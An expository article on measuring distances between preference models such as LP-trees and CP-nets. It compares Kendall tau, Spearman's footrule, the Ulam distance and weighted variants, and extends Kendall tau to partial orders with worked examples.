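# Measuring the distance between two preference orderings and approximating it tractably

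## Preference models and the orderings they induce

A preference model is a description from which one can work out how a person or group ranks a set of options. It may be a list from best to worst, or a few rules that settle even comparisons nobody has considered individually. Many purposes require a numerical distance between two models that cover the same options. For example, a retailer needs one to group customers by taste, and a committee needs one to measure how far it is from consensus.

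Li and Kazimipour (2018), in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, give an example small enough to work through by hand, in which two travellers choose flights to a conference. A flight leaves early (at least two days ahead) or just in time, travels by day or by night, and has a stop-over or none. The first traveller cares most about leaving early, then about flying by day, and last about having a stop-over. The second cares most about flying at night. Among night flights, he cares first about flying non-stop, then about leaving early. Among day flights, he prefers to leave just in time, and he then wants a stop-over on an early flight but none on a just-in-time flight.

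Neither traveller has ranked any actual flights, but their rules determine how each would rank all eight possible ones. Eight flights make 28 pairs, and the travellers have opposite preferences on 20 of them.

An *outcome* is one complete option, here a flight with a value for each of its three features. The *induced ordering* of a preference model is the ordering of all outcomes that the model implies. Below, the distance between two models means the distance between their induced orderings, even if the models express those orderings differently.

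### Complete, tied and partial orderings

The notation x ≻ y means that x ranks strictly above y. Strict preference is transitive in all the orderings considered here, so if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. A *complete ranking* puts one of any two different outcomes above the other. A *ranking with ties* also compares every pair but can rank two outcomes as equally good. A *partial order* may leave some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls a complete ranking a linear ordering and a ranking with ties a weak ordering, and both names are common in the technical literature.

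Two outcomes are *incomparable* in a model that ranks them in neither direction. This differs from indifference, which is a judgement that the two are equally good. If a day flight and a night flight have the same fare, a traveller who is indifferent between them will take whichever becomes ten dollars cheaper, while a traveller who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose after the discount.

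Incomparability also has more than one cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes missing comparisons that reflection would fill in exactly one way, those that a person could fill in several ways, and those that nothing will fill. Its example of the last is someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A partial order does not record which kind of gap it contains, so a distance computed from the ordering alone must treat all three kinds alike.

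A ranking with ties assumes that indifference is transitive, but people's indifference may not be. In a standard counterexample, each of a thousand cups of coffee contains one more grain of sugar than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair is a tie, yet the first and last cups taste quite different.

A *linear extension* of a partial order is a complete ranking that keeps every preference in the partial order and also orders the pairs that the partial order leaves incomparable. If x ranks above both y and z, while y and z are incomparable, there are two linear extensions: x, y, z and x, z, y. The only linear extension of a complete ranking is the ranking itself.

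Not every number that grows with disagreement deserves the name of distance. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, require a *metric*, a function d that satisfies four conditions for any models A, B and C:

- d(A, B) ≥ 0
- d(A, B) = d(B, A)
- d(A, B) = 0 exactly when A and B are identical
- d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), the triangle inequality

Suppose d is 0 when two people have the same favourite and 1 when they don't. This measure is symmetric and never negative, and it obeys the triangle inequality, but it fails the condition that only identical orderings are at distance 0, because two people can share a favourite and disagree about everything else. The triangle inequality matters most when somebody uses the distance to form groups. If two customers each lie within distance 3 of a third, they lie within distance 6 of each other, so members who are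 all close to a group's centre cannot be far from each other.

Loreggia and colleagues count two preference models as identical when they induce the same ordering, even if the written rules differ.

### Lexicographic preference trees

Both travellers' rules have the form of a *lexicographic preference tree*, or LP-tree. A dictionary orders words by their first letter and turns to the second only when the first letters match. An LP-tree orders alternatives by their features in the same way. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) notes that LP-trees generalise the lexicographic orders that decision theorists have long studied. In an LP-tree, the next most important feature and the preferred value of a feature may both depend on the values of more important features.

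Each node of the tree carries one feature and a table that ranks the feature's values. Every path from the root to a leaf contains each feature exactly once. The comparison of two outcomes starts at the root and follows the branch for their shared value at each node until it reaches a node where they differ. The table at that node determines which outcome is preferred, regardless of the features further down. For example, the second traveller might compare two day flights, one just in time and non-stop, the other early with a stop-over. Both are day flights, so the comparison moves to the departure date. He prefers just in time to early, so he prefers the first flight regardless of the stop-over.

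Any two different outcomes differ on at least one attribute, so an LP-tree orders every pair and induces a complete ranking. Working down the two trees gives the following rankings.

| Position | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | early, day, stop-over | early, night, non-stop |
| 2 | early, day, non-stop | just in time, night, non-stop |
| 3 | early, night, stop-over | early, night, stop-over |
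| 4 | early, night, non-stop | just in time, night, stop-over |
| 5 | just in time, day, stop-over | just in time, day, non-stop |
| 6 | just in time, day, non-stop | just in time, day, stop-over |
| 7 | just in time, night, stop-over | early, day, stop-over |
| 8 | just in time, night, non-stop | early, day, non-stop |

The second traveller ranks the first traveller's favourite flight seventh. Both rank the early night flight with a stop-over third, but they disagree on four of the seven comparisons that involve it, because the two flights each traveller ranks above it are ranked below it by the other.

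LP-trees vary considerably in size. The first traveller's tree has the same order of importance and the same preferred values everywhere, so it collapses to a list of three nodes. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a middle case, in which the order of importance is fixed but the preferred values vary. Such a tree still collapses to a list, but each node has a conditional table. The second traveller's tree does not collapse to a list, because the stop-over matters next after "night" but the departure date matters next after "day", and it needs five nodes. An LP-tree with many features and many such branches can become exponentially large. Li and Kazimipour remark that a full tree amounts to writing out the whole ranking, so there is little point in using one.

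Some definitions are looser than this one. For example, *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based and Generalized Additive Utilities-based Languages* (2021) allows several features at a single node, to represent people who rank combinations of values as a whole.

### Conditional preference networks

An LP-tree requires an order of importance, and a person may not have one. Somebody can prefer early flights to late ones and day flights to night ones without ranking one preference above the other. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, can represent that person's preferences. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, built the model from statements of the form "given this, I prefer that, all else being equal". They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square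 one for their living room. He meant only tables alike in height, wood, finish and price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) treats CP-nets at length as a compact language for such preferences.

A CP-net has one node for each feature. Arrows run into a feature from its *parents*, the features whose values affect the person's preferences over its values. Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of parent values, and each row ranks the feature's values. A feature without parents has a single row.

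The rows directly compare only *swap pairs*, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one feature. A *worsening flip* changes one feature to a value that the relevant row ranks lower. One outcome ranks above another when a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second, and the two are incomparable if no chain connects them in either direction. Boutilier and colleagues proved that for acyclic nets, those whose arrows form no loop, these chains give exactly the preferences on which all the linear extensions agree.

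Three small nets show how much the result can vary. Each has a feature A with values a and a', and a feature B with values b and b'.

- P: a ≻ a' and b ≻ b'.
- Q: a' ≻ a and b ≻ b'.
- R: b ≻ b'; if b holds, a ≻ a'; if b' holds, a' ≻ a.

In P and Q neither feature has a parent. In R, B is the parent of A. The induced orderings look like this, with better outcomes higher up and each line standing for one worsening flip:

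```
      P                 Q               R

      ab               a'b              ab
     /  \             /   \             |
  ab'    a'b        ab    a'b'         a'b
     \  /             \   /             |
     a'b'              ab'             a'b'


|


ab'
```

P ranks five of the six pairs. It does not rank ab' against a'b, because changing one to the other improves one feature and worsens the other, and no row of P compares the two changes. Q leaves a different pair unranked, ab and a'b', and only R induces a complete ranking.

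R has the same structure as a dinner example from Boutilier and colleagues, in which a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. They call it somewhat surprising that these statements order all four dinners. The diner never said that soup matters more than wine, but every dinner with fish soup ranks above every dinner with vegetable soup because a parent's preference takes priority over its child's under the all-else-equal reading.

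That priority does not settle every comparison. The same authors add a main course, with meat preferred to fish, and let the choice of soup depend on it. The diner prefers fish soup before a meat course and vegetable soup before a fish course. The eight possible dinners form 28 pairs, and the net ranks all but one of them. It does not rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner violates the diner's preferences for soup and wine, while the second violates only the preference for the main course, and the net does not determine whether two small violations are worse than one large one.

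In a net with no arrows, the n binary features are all independent of each other, and one outcome ranks above another only when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Such a net ranks 3^n - 2^n pairs of outcomes. That is 19 of 28 pairs for three features, but only 58,025 of 523,776, or about 11%, for ten. A distance between two such nets therefore depends heavily on how it treats pairs that one or both of them leave unranked.

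P shows how the two kinds of model are related. Its linear extensions are ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' and ab ≻ a'b ≻ ab' ≻ a'b'. An LP-tree gives the first if A is the more important feature and the second if B is. Boutilier and colleagues generalise this idea in their proof that every acyclic CP-net has a linear extension. They take a feature without parents, put all outcomes with its best value above all outcomes with its next best, and repeat the step inside each group with the remaining features.

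Different tables can also induce the same ordering. Suppose we redraw P with an arrow from A to B and write b ≻ b' in both rows of B's table. The description is longer, but the ordering is the same, so the distance between the two versions should be zero.

The definition of a CP-net allows two features to be each other's parents. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences are sensible, and both matching meals rank above both mismatched ones. No acyclic net can express them, because an acyclic net always has a single best outcome and this diner has two. Other loops are inconsistent. Suppose somebody prefers b given a, b' given a', a' given b, and a given b'. Then a'b improves on ab,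 a'b' improves on a'b, ab' improves on a'b', and ab improves on ab', so every outcome ranks above itself. This cannot happen in an acyclic net, and Loreggia and colleagues define their distances only for acyclic nets.

Ties inside the tables can cause the same trouble. If someone is indifferent between a and a', but prefers b given a and b' given a', then ab ranks above ab', ab' ties with a'b', a'b' ranks above a'b, and a'b ties with ab. Most work on CP-nets therefore allows only strict preferences in the tables. Two different outcomes of such a net can be incomparable but never tied.

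### The size of the induced ordering

With n binary features there are 2^n outcomes and 2^(n-1)(2^n - 1) pairs of outcomes. Li and Kazimipour point out that five features already give 496 pairs, too many to ask a customer about. The model stays small as long as no feature has many parents, because a binary feature with k parents has 2^k rows in its table. *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2017) describes a small fixed limit on the number of parents as the customary assumption. The last column below gives the largest number of rows an acyclic CP-net can have if no feature has more than two parents.

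| Binary features | Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes | Table rows at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 35 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 549,755,289,600 | 75 |

A person could write out the 75 rows of such a model in an afternoon. Comparing two models of this size on every pair of outcomes would take about 550 billion comparisons. For a CP-net, each comparison is a *dominance test*, a search for a chain of worsening flips, which may itself take a long time.

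An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. Checking every pair of outcomes takes polynomial time when the input is two complete lists of outcomes, because the lists are already long, but it takes exponential time when the input is two sets of tables.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a short chain of worsening flips proves that one outcome ranks above another. A problem is *coNP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no question whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Do these two models induce the same ordering?" is one of these questions when single comparisons are easy, because a pair of outcomes that the models order differently proves that the answer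 is "no". Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

*PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that the dominance test is PSPACE-complete when a CP-net may contain loops. *#P* ("sharp P") problems ask how many solutions there are, where a computer can check any single solution in polynomial time, and *#P-complete* problems are the hardest of these. Counting the pairs that two compact models rank in opposite order is a #P problem whenever a single pair is easy to compare.

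## Choosing a distance between two complete rankings

The two travellers from Li and Kazimipour put 20 of the 28 pairs of flights in opposite order. This count is the *Kendall tau distance*. It is one of several distances in common use, and they can disagree about which of two rankings lies closer to a third. To compare them on the flights, number the flights from 1 to 8 in the first traveller's order. The second traveller's ranking, best flight first, is then:

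```
4  8  3  7  6  5  1  2
```

### Four candidates

Each pair of flights in which the larger number comes before the smaller is an *inversion* and adds one to the Kendall tau distance. Flight 8, for example, comes before six flights that the first traveller prefers to it, which makes six inversions. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, use an equivalent definition, the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turn one ranking into the other. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so 20 inversions need at least 20 swaps. Twenty are also enough, because a list that is not yet in order always has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them removes one inversion.

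*Spearman's footrule* adds up how many places each outcome moves between the two rankings. Flights 1 to 8 move 6, 6, 0, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 6 places, for a total of 26. Flight 3 adds nothing to this total because both travellers rank it third, but it belongs to four of the 20 inversions.

*Spearman's squared-rank distance* squares each of those moves before adding them, which gives 128. The three flights that move six places account for 108 of that. Half the total, 64, is also the sum, over all inverted pairs, of the number of places between the two flights in the first traveller's ranking. The squared-rank distance is not a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. It is 2 from abc to bac and 2 from bac to bca, but 6 from abc to bca. Its square root is a metric.

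The *Ulam distance* is the smallest number of outcomes one must remove and reinsert elsewhere to turn the first ranking into the second. The outcomes that stay put are the largest set that both rankings order in the same way. Here, no three flights appear in the same order in both rankings, so two stay and six must move.

| Distance | Between the travellers | Largest possible for n outcomes | For 8 flights | Share of the largest |
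|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | 20 | n(n-1)/2 | 28 | 0.71 |
| Footrule | 26 | n²/2, rounded down | 32 | 0.81 |
| Squared-rank | 128 | n(n²-1)/3 | 168 | 0.76 |
| Ulam | 6 | n-1 | 7 | 0.86 |

All four distances are large for these two travellers, so the choice hardly matters here, but it matters more in other cases. Suppose a traveller moves her favourite flight to the bottom of her list and leaves the rest in order. The Kendall tau distance between her old and new rankings is 7, the footrule 14, the squared-rank distance 56 and the Ulam distance 1. Suppose she instead swaps her first flight with her second, her third with her fourth, and so on down the list. The distances, in the same order, are then 4, 8, 8 and 4. The second change is larger than the first by the Ulam distance but smaller by the other three.

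The Ulam distance is well suited to rankings that differ mainly because people misjudge or misplace single items. The Kendall tau distance directly measures how often two people would choose differently when offered two options.

### Putting the distance on a scale from 0 to 1

A distance of 20 is large for rankings of eight flights but small for rankings of a thousand, so distances are usually divided by their largest possible value, as in the last column of the table. Dividing by a fixed number preserves the conditions for a metric. For Kendall tau, the result is the probability that the two rankings disagree on a randomly drawn pair, so it can be estimated by sampling pairs.

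However, the normalised values of different distances are not on the same scale. For two unrelated rankings of eight outcomes, the Kendall tau distance averages 14, or 0.50 of its maximum, and the footrule averages 21, or 0.66 of its maximum. So 0.71 and 0.81 both mean that the travellers disagree more than two unrelated rankings would on average, but the difference between the two values is not meaningful by itself.

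Two people can also have a normalised footrule of 1 without holding opposite preferences. The ranking 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 moves every flight four places from the first traveller's order, so its footrule is the maximum of 32. But it contains only 16 inversions, which gives a normalised Kendall tau distance of 0.57. That distance is 1 only when one ranking is the complete reverse of the other.

Statisticians also use the name "Kendall's tau" for a correlation coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for opposite ones. It equals 1 minus twice the normalised distance, which gives about -0.43 for the travellers.

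### The axioms behind pair counting

One can also start from conditions that a distance ought to meet and see which distances are left. The mathematician John Kemeny did this in 1959, for rankings that may contain ties, and published the proof with Laurie Snell in 1962. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, restate his five conditions:

- The distance is a metric.
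- *Neutrality*: renaming the outcomes does not change the distance.
- *Betweenness*: if ranking B lies between A and C, then d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C). For complete rankings, B lies between A and C when it agrees with at least one of them on every pair.
- *Reducibility*: if two rankings start or end in the same way, deleting the shared part does not change the distance.
- *Unit*: the smallest distance above zero is 1.

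Only the pair-counting distance meets all five, and betweenness does most of the work. To see how, suppose that swapping the first and second outcomes costs c₁ and swapping the second and third costs c₂. By neutrality, these costs depend only on the positions. There are two ways to get from xyz to zyx by swapping neighbours:

```
xyz → yxz → yzx → zyx      cost c₁ + c₂ + c₁
xyz → xzy → zxy → zyx      cost c₂ + c₁ + c₂
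```

The rankings xyz and zyx disagree on every pair, so every ranking along the way lies between them. By betweenness, both totals equal the distance from xyz to zyx, so c₁ = c₂. The same argument works further down a longer list, so swapping two neighbours moves a ranking the same distance at every position. The distance between two complete rankings is then the distance for one swap times the number of swaps needed, which is the number of inversions.

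The footrule meets the metric and neutrality conditions but fails betweenness. The distance from xyz to zyx is 4, but the distances through the intermediate ranking yxz add up to 2 + 4 = 6. An even cruder measure, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for any others, also meets every condition except betweenness.

Dropping reducibility does not admit any other distances, even though it looks like the condition that forbids giving extra weight to the top of the list. The two-path argument never uses it, and Farnoud and Milenkovic proved that complete rankings do not need it, a result they call rather surprising. They conjectured the same for rankings with ties, which Can and Storcken had already proved in their working paper. Can and Storcken also showed that none of the other four conditions is redundant by giving, for each, a function that fails it and meets the rest.

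This strengthens the case for pair counting, because the case rests on fewer assumptions. It also makes the case easier to challenge on a single assumption, betweenness, which anyone who thinks position matters has to reject.

### Counting inversions quickly

Checking all n(n-1)/2 pairs is slow for long lists. *Merge sort*, a standard sorting method, can count the inversions while it puts the second traveller's list in order:

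1. Split the list in half, and keep splitting until every piece holds one number.
2. Merge neighbouring pieces into sorted lists, always taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front.
3. Whenever that number comes from the right-hand piece, add to the count however many numbers are still waiting in the left-hand piece. All of them are larger, and all of them stood ahead of it in the original list.

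| Round | Pieces to merge | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 with 8; 3 with 7; 6 with 5; 1 with 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 8 with 3 7; 5 6 with 1 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 3 4 7 8 with 1 2 5 6 | 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 |

In the last round, flights 1 and 2 each pass all four numbers on the left, and flights 5 and 6 each pass the remaining 7 and 8. The three rounds give 1 + 7 + 12 = 20. Any two flights come from opposite pieces in exactly one merge, so the method counts each inversion exactly once. Gusfield (2010) writes out the proof in *Counting Inversions in a Permutation*, and says he found the proof in his class's textbook deficient.

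Merge sort processes a list of n outcomes in about log₂ n rounds of at most n steps each, so its running time is O(n log n). With 20 binary features, that is about 21 million steps instead of 550 billion comparisons. But merge sort needs both rankings written out as lists, and each additional binary feature doubles their length.

Chan and Pătraşcu reduced the time for counting inversions to O(n√log n), as Rahul (2016) recounts in *New Results for Adaptive and Approximate Counting of Inversions*. Their algorithm assumes a computer that can do arithmetic on whole machine words in one step, while merge sort needs only comparisons. For a million outcomes, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but these numbers don't give the actual speed-up because the notation omits constant factors. Rahul notes that, oddly, counting inversions on such a computer seems to be harder than sorting,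 for which faster algorithms exist.

Similar rankings take less time to compare. The algorithm in *Counting Inversions Adaptively* (2015) runs in O(n + n√log(Inv/n)) time, where Inv is the number of inversions. The running time is proportional to n if each outcome takes part in only a few inversions. For unrelated rankings, Inv is close to n²/4, so the algorithm does not improve on Chan and Pătraşcu's.

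### The footrule as an approximation

The footrule is easier still. One pass over the first list records each outcome's position, and one pass over the second adds up the differences, so the time is proportional to n. It can stand in for the Kendall tau distance because of an inequality from Diaconis and Graham (1977), in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray*. If K is the Kendall tau distance and F the footrule between the same two complete rankings, then

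K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

For the travellers this reads 20 ≤ 26 ≤ 40.

The right-hand half is easy to prove. K swaps of adjacent outcomes turn one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two outcomes by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule.

To prove the left-hand half, we sort the second traveller's list by swapping flights. Let p be the last position whose flight belongs further down the list, and let t be the position where that flight belongs. Every flight in positions p + 1 to t is either in its place or belongs further up. They can't all belong within that stretch, because the flight now at p belongs at t, so at least one of them belongs at p or above. We swap that flight with the one at p. If they are k places apart, each moves k places nearer its own place, and the footrule falls by 2k. The swap changes the order of at most 2k - 1 pairs, namely the two flights themselves and each of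 them with the k - 1 flights in between. So the footrule falls by more than the number of inversions does. Repeating this until the list is in order brings both numbers to zero, so the footrule must have started at least as high as the number of inversions.

If the footrule is 26, the Kendall tau distance must lie between 13 and 26. Dividing the footrule by √2 estimates the Kendall tau distance to within a factor of √2, about 1.41. Here the estimate is 18.4 and the true value is 20.

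The ratio F/K depends on how similar the rankings are. It is exactly 2 when they differ by one swap of neighbours, about 4/3 on average for long unrelated rankings, and close to 1 for a long list and its reversal. Kumar and Vassilvitskii measured this ratio on web searches in *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (2010). For about 80,000 queries, they compared the order of the top ten results with a ranking of those results based on users' clicks, and the ratio averaged 1.76. For about 140,000 queries with human ratings of the top five results, it averaged 1.80. Dividing F by √2 would therefore typically have overestimated the Kendall tau distance.

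The two distances tend to rise and fall together. Ekhad's *Explicit Expressions for Many mixed moments of the Number of Inversions* gives their correlation over long random rankings as 3/√10, or about 0.95. People's rankings are not random, so this is only a rough guide to how closely the footrule will track the other distance on real preferences.

With merge sort available, saving a factor of log n is rarely a strong reason to accept an error of this size. The inequality is more useful to a committee that wants the ranking with the smallest total distance to its members' rankings. Kumar and Vassilvitskii point out that this problem is NP-hard for Kendall tau but takes polynomial time for the footrule. The ranking that is best by the footrule has at most twice the smallest possible Kendall tau total. Its Kendall tau total is at most its footrule total, which is at most the footrule total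 of the ranking that is best by Kendall tau. That footrule total is at most twice the same ranking's Kendall tau total. However, the best of the members' own rankings has the same guarantee, by the triangle inequality.

### Giving the top of the list more weight

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is 1 whether they differ by a swap of the top two items or of the bottom two, even though the order at the top often matters more. A traveller who will book only one flight has little reason to care about the order of her seventh and eighth choices. In Kumar and Vassilvitskii's web search data, users clicked the first result at a rate of 0.488, the second at 0.146, and the ninth and tenth both at 0.027, so swapping the top two results affects far more users than swapping the bottom two.

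Kumar and Vassilvitskii propose two kinds of weight. With *element weights*, each outcome has a weight, and an inversion of x and y adds the product of their weights to the distance. With *position weights*, each place in the list has a penalty for swapping neighbours there. An outcome that moves gets the average penalty of the places it passes through, an outcome that stays put gets 1, and an inversion adds the product of the two outcomes' values to the distance.

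Farnoud and Milenkovic also assign a weight to swapping neighbours at each position, but they define the distance as the smallest total weight of any series of such swaps that turns one ranking into the other.

The table compares these distances on four items whose original order is abcd. The element weights of a, b, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Swapping neighbours has a weight of 1 at the top of the list, 0.5 in the middle and 0.25 at the bottom.

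| New order | Kendall tau | Element weights | Position weights | Cheapest swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bacd | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| acbd | 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| abdc | 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| cbad | 3 | 26 | 2.0625 | 2 |

Can and Storcken's theorem implies that none of the weighted distances can keep all of Kemeny's conditions. Fixed element weights violate neutrality, because the distance depends on which outcomes change places. They keep betweenness and still give a metric, because the distance is a sum over inverted pairs, each with a constant weight. A retailer can use such weights to make its bestsellers count for more, but not to make each customer's own favourites matter most, because an outcome's weight is the same wherever a customer ranks it.

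Position weights do express it, and they preserve neutrality and symmetry. Kumar and Vassilvitskii state that they also preserve the triangle inequality, but it fails in the example. The distance from abcd to acbd is 0.25 and from acbd to cbad is 1.125, for a total of 1.375, but the direct distance from abcd to cbad is 2.0625. Their proof converts position weights into element weights, which, as they note, depend on the rankings being compared. The three sides of the triangle therefore use three different sets of weights, so the argument for fixed element weights doesn't apply.

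The Diaconis-Graham inequality still holds because it involves only two rankings at a time. Kumar and Vassilvitskii define a matching weighted footrule for each kind of weight, and it lies between one and two times the weighted Kendall tau distance. They also let an inversion's contribution to the distance depend on how different the two outcomes are, so that swapping near-duplicates adds little. With that addition, they prove only that each distance is at most three times the other.

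The cheapest-swaps distance obeys the triangle inequality because a series of swaps from A to B followed by one from B to C also gets from A to C. In the example, going from abcd to cbad through acbd gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the same as the direct distance. The measure keeps a weaker form of betweenness. If two rankings disagree on more than one pair, going through at least one ranking between them adds nothing to the distance, but going through others may. For example, bacd also lies between abcd and cbad, but going through it gives 2.5. The cheapest-swaps distance is the better of the two position-based distances for anyone who wants both top-weighting and a metric, for instance to group customers.

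This distance takes more computation. Farnoud and Milenkovic give an exact O(n²) method for swap costs that never increase down the list, and an approximation within a factor of two for arbitrary costs. If some swap has zero cost, two different rankings can be at distance zero, so the distance is no longer strictly a metric. This would happen with the ninth and tenth results if the costs were taken from the click rates above.

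Choosing the weights is harder. Farnoud and Milenkovic leave that to the application. For search results they suggest using click rates, and for voting, experiments on how people perceive ranks. Kumar and Vassilvitskii tested several sets of weights and found that Kendall tau and the footrule agreed better with weights than without. With one common set, their correlation rose from 0.960 to 0.978. They had no independent record of which rankings users found similar, so the result is evidence that the weighted distances are consistent with each other, but not that the weights match what people care about.

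## Dealing with ties and incomparable options

The Kendall tau distance compares complete rankings, so it gives no answer when a model leaves a pair unranked. The nets P and Q both do this. In P, a ≻ a' and b ≻ b'. In Q, a' ≻ a and b ≻ b'. Their induced orderings treat the six pairs of outcomes as follows:

| Pair | Higher in P | Higher in Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab and ab' | ab | ab | same order |
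| a'b and a'b' | a'b | a'b | same order |
| ab and a'b | ab | a'b | opposite order |
| ab' and a'b' | ab' | a'b' | opposite order |
| ab and a'b' | ab | unranked | one-sided |
| ab' and a'b | unranked | a'b | one-sided |

The two pairs that the models rank in opposite order still count 1 each. It is less clear how much to add for a *one-sided* pair, which only one model ranks. Here, a model leaves a pair "unranked" if it either ties the two outcomes or treats them as incomparable, since both cases raise the same question.

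### Four extensions of Kendall tau

One approach is to add a fixed penalty p for each one-sided pair. The distance that Loreggia and colleagues call KTD does this, and also adds 1 for each pair in opposite order and nothing for a pair that both models order the same way or that neither ranks. For P and Q this gives 2 + 2p, or 3 with the p = 0.5 used in their experiments. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, had used the same kind of penalty for lists that show only the first k items of a ranking. They call p = 0 the optimistic choice, because it counts only definite disagreements, and p = 0.5 the neutral one.

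The other three answers use linear extensions, the complete rankings that fill a model's gaps without contradicting it. P and Q have two each, and the table gives the Kendall tau distances between P's extensions and Q's.

| | a'b ≻ ab ≻ a'b' ≻ ab' | a'b ≻ a'b' ≻ ab ≻ ab' |
|---|---|---|
| ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' | 3 | 4 |
| ab ≻ a'b ≻ ab' ≻ a'b' | 2 | 3 |

The *closest-pair distance* is the smallest entry, 2. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) call it the nearest neighbour distance in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*. The *average distance* is the mean of all the entries, 3.

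The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any extension of either model to the nearest extension of the other. In the table, these nearest distances are the smallest entries in each row (3 and 2) and each column (2 and 3), so the Hausdorff distance is 3. This is less than the table's largest entry, 4, because every extension of P or Q is within 3 of some extension of the other.

The penalty, average and Hausdorff versions agree on P and Q only because the example is so symmetrical. Each net leaves exactly one pair unranked that the other ranks, and no pair is unranked in both.

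### Why p must be at least one half

For any pair of outcomes x and y, a model is in one of three states: x above y, y above x, or neither. KTD sets the distance between the first two states to 1 and the distance from either of them to the third to p. The triangle inequality fails only if going from "x above y" to "y above x" through "neither" is shorter than going directly, which happens when p + p is less than 1. If p is at least 0.5, the inequality holds for every pair and therefore for the sum over all pairs.

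A smaller p really does break the inequality for CP-nets. Take P, the net R from earlier, and a net T that is R with the roles of the two features exchanged:

- R induces ab ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' ≻ ab'.
- T induces ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b' ≻ a'b.

R and T have their last three outcomes in opposite order, so they are 3 apart. P is at distance 1 + p from each, since it orders one pair the opposite way and leaves ab' and a'b unranked. With p = 0.4, the route from R to T through P has length 2.8, shorter than the direct distance of 3.

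A second problem with p = 0 is that different orderings can be at distance 0. A model that ranks nothing would be at distance 0 from every other model. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) similarly notes that the unmodified Kendall tau distance is not a metric on rankings with ties.

At the other end, p = 1 would still give a metric, but a model that ranks nothing would then be as far from a complete ranking as the reversed ranking is. Loreggia and colleagues require 0.5 ≤ p < 1 because they want each CP-net to have a unique most distant net, at least among nets that share an order of the features.

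Within that range, the choice of p can change which of two models is closer to a third. A model with 10 pairs in opposite order and no one-sided pairs is at distance 10 for any p. A model with 8 pairs in opposite order and 3 one-sided pairs is closer when p = 0.5, at distance 9.5, but farther when p = 0.8, at distance 10.4.

Kemeny's betweenness condition fixes p at 0.5. A tie between x and y lies between the two strict orders, so its distances to them, each equal to p, must add up to 1. The mathematician Kenneth Bogart later extended Kemeny and Snell's approach to partial orders.

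If we write each ordering as the set of its statements of the form "x ranks above y", KTD with p = 0.5 is half the size of the two sets' *symmetric difference*, which contains every statement that belongs to exactly one of them. This is because a pair in opposite order contributes two statements, one from each ordering, while a one-sided pair contributes one. P and Q each contain five statements and share two, so their symmetric difference has 3 + 3 = 6 statements, and KTD is 3. Kemeny's own distance is the full 6, because he set the smallest possible step to 1, and when ties are allowed the smallest step is breaking a single tie.

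### Normalising when many pairs are unranked

Loreggia and colleagues divide KTD by the number of pairs that at least one of the two nets ranks, because dividing by the number of all pairs would understate disagreement when many pairs are unranked. For example, a net of ten independent binary features ranks only about 11% of its pairs. Reversing every preference in its tables reverses the order of all those pairs and leaves the rest unranked. The two nets then disagree on every pair that either ranks, so their distance is 1, whereas dividing by the number of all pairs would give about 0.11.

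The normalised distance satisfies the triangle inequality even though this denominator changes from one pair of models to the next. Suppose A and C are at KTD k, m pairs are ranked by A, C or both, and a third model B ranks t pairs that neither A nor C ranks. Each of those t pairs adds p to the distance from A to B and p to the distance from B to C, so the two distances add up to at least k + t. Both denominators are at most m + t. The normalised distances therefore add up to at least (k + t)/(m + t), which is at least k/m, the normalised distance from A to C, because k cannot exceed m.

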